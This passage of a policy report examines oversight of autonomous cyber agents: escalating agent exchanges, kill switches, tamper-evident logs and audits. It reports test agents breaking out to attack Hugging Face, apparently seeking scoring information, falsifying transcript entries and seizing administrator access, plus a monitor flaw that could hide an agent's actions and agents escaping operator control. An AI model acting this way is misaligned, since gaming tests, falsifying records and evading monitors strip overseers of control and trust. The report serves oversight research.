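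Suppose one agent in such an exchange always responds with an action *a* times as large as the one that provoked it, measured for example in machines affected, and the other agent's response is always *b* times as large. Each full round then multiplies the size of the conflict by *a* × *b*, so the conflict grows if the product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.8, the product is 1.2, and after ten rounds the conflict is about six times its original size. With *b* = 0.6, the product is 0.9, and the conflict shrinks to about a third of its original size over the same ten rounds.

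Real agents don't respond in fixed proportions, but the example shows why testing one agent alone isn't enough. The wholesaler can measure *a* but can't know *b*. Capping its own agent's response is the only protection that doesn't depend on the opponent. That is a good reason to send any decision to widen a block to a human, as Yazdinejad and colleagues propose.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) add in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that a wrong defensive action can also open gaps for an attacker. Many experimental agents' actions are hard to explain, so an operator who sees a block spreading may not know whether to intervene. Yazdinejad and colleagues find that current rules lack safeguards for defensive measures that could escalate or cross borders.

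### The comparison with high-frequency trading

Well-documented cases of two agents escalating like this on live networks are hard to find. Finance has more experience with such fast interactions, because high-frequency trading programs buy and sell in response to each other within fractions of a second, faster than people can follow. At a panel discussion reported in the Harvard Gazette article *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens imagined companies running firewalls that trace an intruder to London or Berlin and strike back without human involvement. He expected this to degenerate into something like high-frequency trading.

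Josephine Wolff of Tufts University argued on the same panel that the more companies intrude on other people's networks in self-defence, the less likely anyone is to de-escalate. Both speakers were talking about hack-back, which is mostly illegal. The wholesaler's agent never left its own network but still took part in the same kind of feedback.

The best-known failure of automated trading happened on 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

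High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. At the day's low, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent.

At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where these contracts traded, paused them for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price started to recover. The prices of individual shares kept swinging wildly for several more minutes. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than shortly before, some at a cent. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator later cancelled those trades.

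People still argue about the causes. The exchange disputed how much the one large seller mattered, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing fake orders that added to the pressure that day. It is clearer that the selling program responded to a signal its own sales helped to raise, much as the wholesaler's agent responded to reconnection attempts its own block had caused.

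### How a market stops itself

The US already had a market-wide trading halt in 2010, but it did not trigger that year because it required a fall of at least 10 percent. Regulators then lowered the thresholds and added price bands for individual shares.

The market-wide halt now depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it again. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. A 7 percent fall stopped trading four times in March 2020.

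The price bands follow each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies they are set 5 percent above and below that average for most of the day, and for smaller companies they are wider. Nobody may trade outside the bands. If the price stays at one of the bands for 15 seconds, the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, and every other trading venue must observe it.

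No official has to decide to halt trading while prices are falling. The SEC approved the rules beforehand, a shared data service calculates the price bands, and the exchanges carry out the halt. The SEC also has slower, discretionary powers to suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days, and all trading for up to 90 days if the president does not object.

Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the price bands produced 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, and traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after investors rushed to sell before prices reached the threshold for a halt. A defensive agent that halts at a publicly known threshold could have a similar problem, since an attacker might trigger the halt on purpose.

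### What the internet lacks

These halts work because a market can act as if it had one venue, one clock and one regulator. In 2010 the futures contract traded on a single exchange, which could pause it. Shares traded on many venues with different rules, which made the confusion worse, and the reform forced those venues to halt together. Synchronised clocks let them all begin and end a pause at the same time. The SEC can bind every US stock exchange, but the CFTC regulates futures, so the two regulators still have to coordinate.

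An attack on the wholesaler may pass through networks in several countries. No central exchange can pause both agents. The owners record events on their own clocks, which may differ by more than the 20 seconds between one reaction and the next. No single regulator can give orders to the wholesaler, the cloud company and the criminal.

A market has other advantages. Everyone can see the price, whereas no public number shows that a cyber conflict is getting out of control. Exchanges know who their members are and can cancel absurd trades, but nobody can undo a missed delivery of insulin. A trading halt also stops both buyers and sellers, most of whom want to avoid a crash, whereas the criminal's agent carries on if the wholesaler's agent pauses.

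A group of defenders could still copy part of the system. Members of a federation such as Britain's planned Cyber Shield might agree that if 20 of them widen blocks against the same cloud company within a minute, all their agents will stop widening their blocks against it for five minutes while people investigate. Like a price band, this would limit how far the blocks could widen while leaving existing defences in place. It would bind only the members, who would first need a shared way to count blocks.

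### Three ways to halt an agent

The deployer is closest to a defensive agent and can stop it by revoking its logins or by disconnecting or switching off the machine it runs on. These two channels should share as few components as possible. Suppose each one fails in 5 percent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25 percent of emergencies. But if both channels depend on a login server that is unavailable in 3 percent of emergencies, both fail at least 3 percent of the time, which is 12 times as often. An intruder who has taken over the login server could cause this failure deliberately.

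Companies have begun to sell this kind of control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Halting the agent doesn't undo what it has done. If the wholesaler halts its agent, the pharmacies it blocked stay blocked until somebody unblocks them. The deployer therefore has to decide beforehand which measures stay in place after a halt and who reviews them.

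Responders also can't halt a contest until they know something is wrong. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default because the activity is paused if they can't decide. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In the wholesaler's case, however, 30 minutes is long enough for 90 reactions. OpenAI says it aims to fully automate shutdown for severe cases.

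An automated stop would depend even more heavily on the monitor, which may miss a lot. For a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each to test its own monitoring. According to Axios, half of the attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary failures.

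The developer of the underlying model can intervene remotely, by suspending one customer's account or by withdrawing the model from everyone. Suspending an account does little harm to others if the developer has identified the right customer. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how fast withdrawal can be. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) reports that the company complied within hours. The think tank CEPA points out that customers had no transition period.

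Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes his argument that the US has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard. A stock exchange, by contrast, has narrow powers and precise triggers for using them.

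Neither kind of suspension works on an open-weight model that the attacker has already downloaded. The remaining option is to block the services an attacker needs to operate. Csernatoni and Pawlak call these services choke points and list access to hosted models, cloud computing, hosting and payment. They want clear legal authority to cut hostile actors off from them, and ways to suspend agents whose behaviour changes after deployment.

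A cloud company can switch off a server within minutes, but it may take hours or days to establish that the server is hostile and that the company is allowed to act. Cutting off payment is even slower, because a server with a month's rent paid in advance will keep running. Either measure can harm bystanders, as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains did in 2014. If the server belongs to another victim, switching it off stops that victim's business too.

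| Means | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Whom else it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the agent's logins or disconnecting its machine | The deployer | Seconds to minutes after someone decides | The deployer, now less protected, and anyone whom existing blocks still affect |
| Suspending an account | The developer or its cloud partner | Minutes, once it has identified the account | The customer, if the suspicion is wrong |
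| Withdrawing a model | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | Hours in June 2026 | Every customer, including defenders under attack |
| Cutting off computing or hosting | Cloud and hosting companies, sometimes under a court order | Minutes to carry out, often days to justify | Others on the same servers, or a victim whose machine the attacker uses |
| Cutting off payment | Banks and payment companies | Days to weeks | Customers whom the company flags by mistake |

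The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except for the June case. They suggest that only the first two entries are likely to help during a fast exchange. Defenders can count on the deployer's halt only for their own agents, since an attacker can halt its agent but may choose not to.

Axios also describes a more ambitious 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, under which advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power. Designers would have to harden the chips against determined tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would need to agree to build the mechanism into every one. The scheme would do little about small models that run on ordinary hardware.

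### Agents that no longer depend on an operator

All these methods assume that somebody could be persuaded or compelled to turn the agent off. Some researchers are planning for cases where that isn't true. They use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs, for systems that could run complex campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human direction. Just Security argues that such agents would be extremely valuable to states and could speed up the operations states already conduct against one another.

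An operator could lose control of such an agent if it pursued the wrong goal, if someone sabotaged it, or if another agent's failure spread to it. To keep running afterwards, the agent would have to obtain its own computing power and money and keep its copies working together. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that agents built as tools could become semi-independent attackers that are hard to redirect or shut down.

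This is much more speculative than criminal use of agents like those behind ARTEX. Early versions probably could not sustain themselves, and Matt Tait points out a serious obstacle, which is that the most capable models need something like a supercomputer. If the growth rates that researchers had measured by early 2026 continue, and test results carry over to real operations, the first HACCAs would appear roughly between 2028 and 2030.

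The proposed responses rely on several institutions because no single measure is likely to be enough. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft. Governments would help hospitals and utilities strengthen their systems and would set up shared reporting of strange agent behaviour. Cloud and payment companies would check their customers more carefully, including customers that are AI agents. A state using such an agent for a high-risk operation would need approval from a senior official, based on a written risk assessment, and would build in tested ways to disable the agent.

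Most of these ideas are untested. The customer checks seem the most useful for stopping an agent, because a cloud company can't cut off a renter it can't identify. But an agent needs only one careless provider, so the checks would have to cover nearly the whole industry, including providers in countries that disagree about who counts as hostile.

### Should the law require a kill switch?

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would make developers maintain the means to shut down their models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a company to restrict or disable such a system after incidents such as an AI system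 sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The order would have to be proportionate. Officials could first require the company to limit access or switch off one capability, and could have it move dependent services to an earlier version of the model. The company would carry out the order itself, so the government would not get its own shutdown control. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

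Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough against an intrusion. His objection is convincing for fast exchanges, since the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but it matters less for an agent that misbehaves for days. Thierer also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

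CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that a required switch would be a target, because it would be a deliberate weakness in systems that banks and power grids depend on. The Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device, had a similar weakness in its built-in access for the US government, and researchers found a serious flaw in that access within a year.

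The comparison is only partly fair. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June, so for such models the law would mostly require an ability that already exists. The danger is that an attacker who stole the authority to order a shutdown, or faked the evidence for an emergency order, could disarm thousands of defenders with one command before attacking. Requiring several people to approve any halt that affects more than one customer would reduce that risk, but it would also make halts somewhat slower.

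Even a legitimate halt can help an attacker. Suppose 2,000 organisations run defensive agents on the same model and three agents are caught in a runaway exchange. Withdrawing the model would stop those three but leave the other 1,997 organisations without their agents, perhaps in the middle of an attack. Suspending only the three accounts would be far better, and it would be better still to block the three agents from taking new action while keeping their existing blocks and the ordinary fixed rules in place. The bill's graduated steps and its provision for backup systems fit this approach, but a deployer would have to rehearse switching to a backup before relying on one.

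The bill's scope is also a problem because, as CyberScoop notes, the draft exempts incidents during structured testing, which is how the Hugging Face attack began. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Britain has not settled on any comparable power. Its AI minister promised stronger safeguards in October, but the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans included no new regulatory power and no timetable.

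A legal duty to keep a working off switch is reasonable for the largest hosted models if the law also sets precise triggers and requires officials to use the narrowest effective halt. This duty would not have helped the pharmacies, because the criminal could have used a downloaded model that no order could shut down, and the wholesaler's agent did what its owner had allowed. Unless the damage had been enormous, only the wholesaler would have had clear authority to stop it.

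## Who can audit what the agents did?

Pharmacies that want to know why the wholesaler's agent cut them off can show when their orders began to fail, but the wholesaler holds the record of its agent's inputs and actions. The developer knows how the underlying model behaves, and the cloud company knows who rented the attacking servers. None of them has to show the pharmacies anything unless a contract, a court or a regulator requires it.

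An audit needs records good enough to reconstruct what happened and an outsider with the right to read them. Engineers have a fairly clear idea of how to produce the records, but whether an outsider may read them still depends mostly on the goodwill of the company that holds them.

### Before release, at work and after an incident

An auditor can examine a model before its release, a deployed agent while it works, or an incident once it is over.

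| What the auditor examines | Main question | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before release | What can it do, and how does it behave under test? | Access to the model, including a version without safeguards, and the developer's own test results | The developer |
| The deployed agent | Does it stay within its autonomy envelope? | The envelope, a live log of actions and approvals, and the versions now running | The deployer, or a firm that monitors its network |
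| An incident | What happened, and why? | Protected logs from every organisation involved, interviews with staff, and ideally the model itself | Several organisations, each with a part |

A clean result in one of these audits is weak evidence for the others. Suppose an evaluator runs a defensive agent through 300 simulated incidents and it never isolates a healthy machine. At 95 percent confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. An agent that makes 2,000 containment decisions a month could then make 20 mistakes a month, even if the live network resembles the simulation.

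Random checks on the deployed agent can miss those mistakes too. If 20 of its 2,000 decisions are wrong and the auditor reads 100 of them, the sample has about a 36 percent chance of containing no mistakes. The auditor would do better to read every decision that affected another organisation and sample the rest.

After an incident, the auditor may also want to know why the model behaved as it did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A deployer that rents its model can't provide that access, so a full investigation of a defensive agent would often need the developer's cooperation as well.

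### Tying an action to its cause

Yazdinejad and colleagues want each agent's records to link an event to the input the agent received, its assessment and its action. In the wholesaler's case, the event might be a burst of failed logins. The input would be the alert and the list of addresses, the assessment would be 97 percent confidence that an attack is under way, and the action would be a block on 65,536 addresses. If the log contained only the block, an auditor could see what happened to the pharmacies but not whether the agent had misread good information or received bad information.

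Kang and colleagues also propose recording the actions that the agent considered and rejected, any human override, and the state of its software updates. The rejected actions show whether the agent had a narrower block available. The record would also identify the plug-ins and the versions of the model, prompt and policy. If a plug-in turned out to be faulty, an investigator could then look for other deployers that used it.

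All this is useful only if nobody can quietly change the record afterwards. A common method is to chain the entries together with the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint that the referees used in 2016:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

H is the hash function that computes the fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so editing entry 40 also changes the correct fingerprints of entry 41 and every later entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

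Someone who controls the whole log could edit an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving no break in the chain. The deployer can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every minute. That party learns nothing about the log's contents but can later prove what the chain looked like at that time. Only entries from the last minute or so can still be changed without detection.

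The agent must not be able to rewrite the log either. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping the log in a separate store and, for high-impact agents, sending records to it through a one-way channel.

Even a perfect chain proves only that an entry has not changed since the system wrote it. If the agent fed false information into its log, the chain will preserve it. The auditor therefore needs records that do not pass through the agent, such as the firewall's own list of blocked addresses.

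Missing entries are another problem. Kang and colleagues measure evidence completeness, the fraction of required items available when an incident occurs, and set a default pass mark of 95 percent. Suppose an agent took 200 actions, each requiring ten items of evidence. If 80 of the 2,000 items are missing, the log scores 96 percent and passes, even though those 80 could be all the evidence for the eight actions that cut off the pharmacies. A stricter rule would require complete evidence for every high-impact action.

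In Kang and colleagues' scheme, an audit can also change what an agent may do. In one of their hypothetical incidents, an agent whose operating limits no longer match maintenance work revokes logins across a whole organisation. The audit ends by removing the agent's power to revoke logins. The records used in the audit can help assign blame, but they are worth keeping even if nobody sues.

### Approval before release, behaviour afterwards

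Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that European certification does not fit agents. A laboratory can test an ordinary product once and approve it, because the product behaves much the same way each time. An agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings and changes when it gets new tools or reads hostile content, so an agent that passes an assessment today may be less safe on another network next month. Csernatoni and Pawlak want oversight to continue after approval, with live monitoring, logs and firm limits on agents' actions.

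*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a harmless example, an experiment in which Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop. Customers exploited its pricing, and at one point it proposed to deliver goods in person. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system, they talked it into giving goods away. The office trial would have been a poor basis for certifying that the agent could cope with determined reporters, let alone criminals.

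Csernatoni and Pawlak aim this criticism mainly at the EU's certification of technology products, and accept that the AI Act of 2024 partly addresses the problem. The Act's text goes further in their direction than a reader of their paper might expect. For the systems it classes as high-risk, several duties continue after release:

- the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12)
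- its design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use (Article 14)
- deployers must monitor it and keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Article 26)
- the provider, normally the company that sells it, must collect and analyse data on how it performs (Article 72)

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The term covers certain unplanned changes to the system, but probably not an agent that behaves differently only because its surroundings have changed. Article 12 also does not expressly require the log to be tamper-evident.

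The larger difficulty is that these duties may not apply to defensive agents at all. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but under Recital 55, part of the explanatory text before the articles, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A typical defensive agent therefore probably falls outside the list, although recitals only guide interpretation and do not have the force of articles. The exception is less likely to cover an agent that also operates physical switches. Even for systems on the list, the EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

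Csernatoni and Pawlak are right that there is a gap, but the AI Act's part in it has more to do with which systems the Act covers than with one-off approval. The Act already sets continuing duties for high-risk systems, so adding defensive agents that can affect other organisations to the high-risk list would close much of the gap.

Those duties might still be too general for agents. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that deployers must be able to show oversight of each action, since a series of individually harmless steps can leak data or damage a process. The post is not official guidance, and Article 14 mainly governs how providers design systems, while Article 26 covers deployers. Its practical point is still sound, because an auditor can't reconstruct such a series from a model's test results alone. Tech Policy Press' *The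 EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* also lists oversight as one of five areas where agents expose gaps in the Act.

A continuing duty can also be too slow. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, requires manufacturers to keep assessing risks and issuing updates rather than prove that a product has no flaws. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, calls this a smart bet but argues that cybersecurity agents undermine the assumptions behind it. A process designed around how fast people find flaws may not keep up when agents find them.

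### The national-security exclusion

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems that are for sale or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Csernatoni and Pawlak consider this important because some of the most powerful autonomous cyber agents may be built for those purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who operates the system, so a private contractor that runs an attack agent only for an army is also outside the Act.

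The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under Recital 24, the Act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, although an agency that uses it only for national security doesn't have to comply. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) cites the lawyer Emanuele Gambula, who notes that the Act applies even when a military system is used only briefly for civilian purposes. A hospital that bought a defensive agent first developed for an army could not rely on the exclusion.

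Most defensive agents would not be high-risk even if the Act covered them, so coverage would help less than it seems. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi adds that assessing a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Gambula replies that military systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may well make a system reliable, but they don't give an outside auditor the right to see what it did.

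The hardest cases are AI agents that a state runs to protect civilian networks. If an intelligence agency ran defensive agents for an EU country's hospitals, it could describe the work as national security, while the hospitals would describe it as keeping their computers running. The hospitals' description seems closer to the Act's wording, but the government would have strong reasons to prefer the agency's, and much of the evidence would be secret.

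### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a hacking test. The investigation that followed is the best public example of an audit of an incident involving autonomous cyber agents. The agents were offensive, but someone investigating a runaway defensive agent would face many of the same obstacles.

OpenAI investigated its own systems and invited three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

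The outsiders also changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. In July, The Decoder had relayed that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored. The difference matters for preventing another break-in. The researchers found it by reading the agents' recorded reasoning, which only OpenAI could provide.

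#### What the investigators saw

OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July, then for two more visits in August, six days in all. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Its main sources were a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

For the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board and shared 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Until that later visit, the team had thought the name of an important organising agent referred to a phase of the agents' project. Cotra told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short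 leash*) that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

So the choice of records shaped the findings, even though the company cooperated. An auditor who can't search a company's systems depends on staff to decide what is relevant, and they may leave out something important without meaning to. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more when asked, because it was free to refuse.

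#### What they could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the agents' later compromise of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary on Redwood's site, Greenblatt (2026) lists other exclusions: how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the team may not have covered the most important parts.

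OpenAI's own 38-page report, published the same day, covered the full two months of the incident in less depth. The outside team did not see it before publication and could not confirm its claims, so for much of the incident the public has only OpenAI's account.

The records had weaknesses. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests and saw no agent succeed in editing a transcript afterwards, but they could not rule out that one had. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. The team thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the messages in a way that mattered, but a fingerprint held outside OpenAI could have settled much of the question.

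The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct those times. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Missing times would be a serious problem in a contest between two organisations' agents, because an error of a few seconds can change which agent seems to have acted first.

#### An auditor that believes the suspect

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

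The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Wijk described it as "very credulous" because it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents had approved the change.

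Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have caught one. Without the model, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. An auditor could reduce the risk of being misled by putting the same questions to another company's model and having people check a random sample by hand. That would be difficult at OpenAI's offices, because the company would have to give a competitor's model access to its most sensitive records. A neutral facility with its own computers might solve this.

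#### Independence by invitation

The researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private report. They could describe the general terms and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except in the places they marked.

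They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing. They stood by their findings. Any auditor who needs to be invited back has the same worry, though few are as open about it.

The result is credible on the questions it covers, since much of it was embarrassing for OpenAI and the researchers explained its limits at length. It is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the underlying problems, because nobody asked the researchers to check. In *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) similarly complains that companies across the industry have considerable power over the terms on which others examine them.

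### Who can make a company open its records?

#### Evaluators inside the company

Companies can let outside evaluators work on the inside before anything goes wrong. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to pilot this kind of "embedded" evaluation. The researchers examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building.

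CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. As before, the company could redact sensitive information, but this time the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators expected more openness in future. It is sensible to keep an unrepaired weakness secret, but readers should be able to learn that something has been left out.

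In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, but the pilot suggests that controlled devices and supervised visits can reduce that risk. The harder problem is that a company can end a voluntary arrangement when an outsider's presence would be most awkward.

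#### The White House accord and the model of finance

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, but American financial audits are also regulated by law. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act requires a committee of independent directors to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor, and bars the auditor from selling many other services to the same client. It also created a public board that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them.

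The accord has no equivalent of that board. An AI company could appoint a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim to have complied. There is also no settled standard for deciding whether an agent's log is complete or its monitor is good enough, whereas financial auditors apply accounting standards that took decades to develop.

#### Illinois and California

State law can supply some of what the accord lacks. An Illinois law requires the companies it covers to undergo outside audits. How useful those audits are to someone investigating an agent will depend on whether the auditor can see incident records and choose what to test, and on who may read the results. Because the law was written for large model developers, it does not address a wholesaler that sets its own agent's limits badly.

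California's approach is a registry of AI auditors, which can help clients and the public see who offers audits and give them a place to complain about bad ones. But being registered does not show that an auditor is competent, and it does not by itself give the auditor access to a company's records. The two states' approaches would work best together, since requiring companies to hire an auditor does little if anyone can claim the title.

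#### British expertise and European power

The UK AI Security Institute can test advanced models quickly. According to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026), the institute published detailed results within six days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. Farrell attributes this speed to fast recruitment and to paying technical experts twice as much as ordinary civil servants. But the institute has no enforcement powers, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access.

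In September 2026, the US reportedly asked for a delay in British access. Whatever came of the request, the institute's access is vulnerable because it depends on companies that answer to the US government. In June, that government had already shown that it could cut off foreign users of two models in an evening.

The EU has the stronger legal position. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and appoint independent experts to help. It can also seek access to a model's source code and fine a developer that refuses. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026. But Farrell found that the Commission's AI Office offered technical specialists yearly contracts for at most six years, and that in April it still had no lead scientific adviser.

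The EU's powers may also be limited because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), EU officials say their rules are sufficient, while legal experts question how far the rules apply when agents escape from tests. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the attack was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be.

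| Source of auditing power | Can the company refuse? | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Deep access to internal systems | The company controls scope and redactions |
| White House accord | Yes, without legal penalty | Covers six leading companies | No public body inspects the auditors |
| Illinois's audit law | Not lawfully, where the law applies | Makes outside scrutiny a duty | Reaches only the companies it covers |
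| California's registry | A registry gives no access of its own | Makes auditors easier to identify | Listing does not prove competence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Fast, expert public testing | Depends on foreign companies and their government |
| European Commission | Not lawfully, for models under the Act | Can demand evidence and impose fines | Limited reach over unreleased models, and scarce staff |

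Nearly all of these arrangements concern the companies that train models. The wholesaler holds the evidence most useful to the pharmacies, which would probably have to rely on their contract, a lawsuit or a sector regulator to get it. A contract clause giving each side access to the relevant part of the other's agent log after an outage would be easy to write before an incident but very hard to negotiate during one.

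### Would a standing board do better?

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents that involve several companies, and it can compel testimony and documents. Aircraft makers and airlines contribute specialists, but the board runs the investigation and decides what caused the accident. It cannot fine anyone, which makes it easier to concentrate on the cause. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Indian Express that AI companies could give investigators access to their systems, since makers of nuclear and aircraft systems do so despite their own concerns about intellectual property.

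The US has tried something similar for computer security. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and industry. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used program Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

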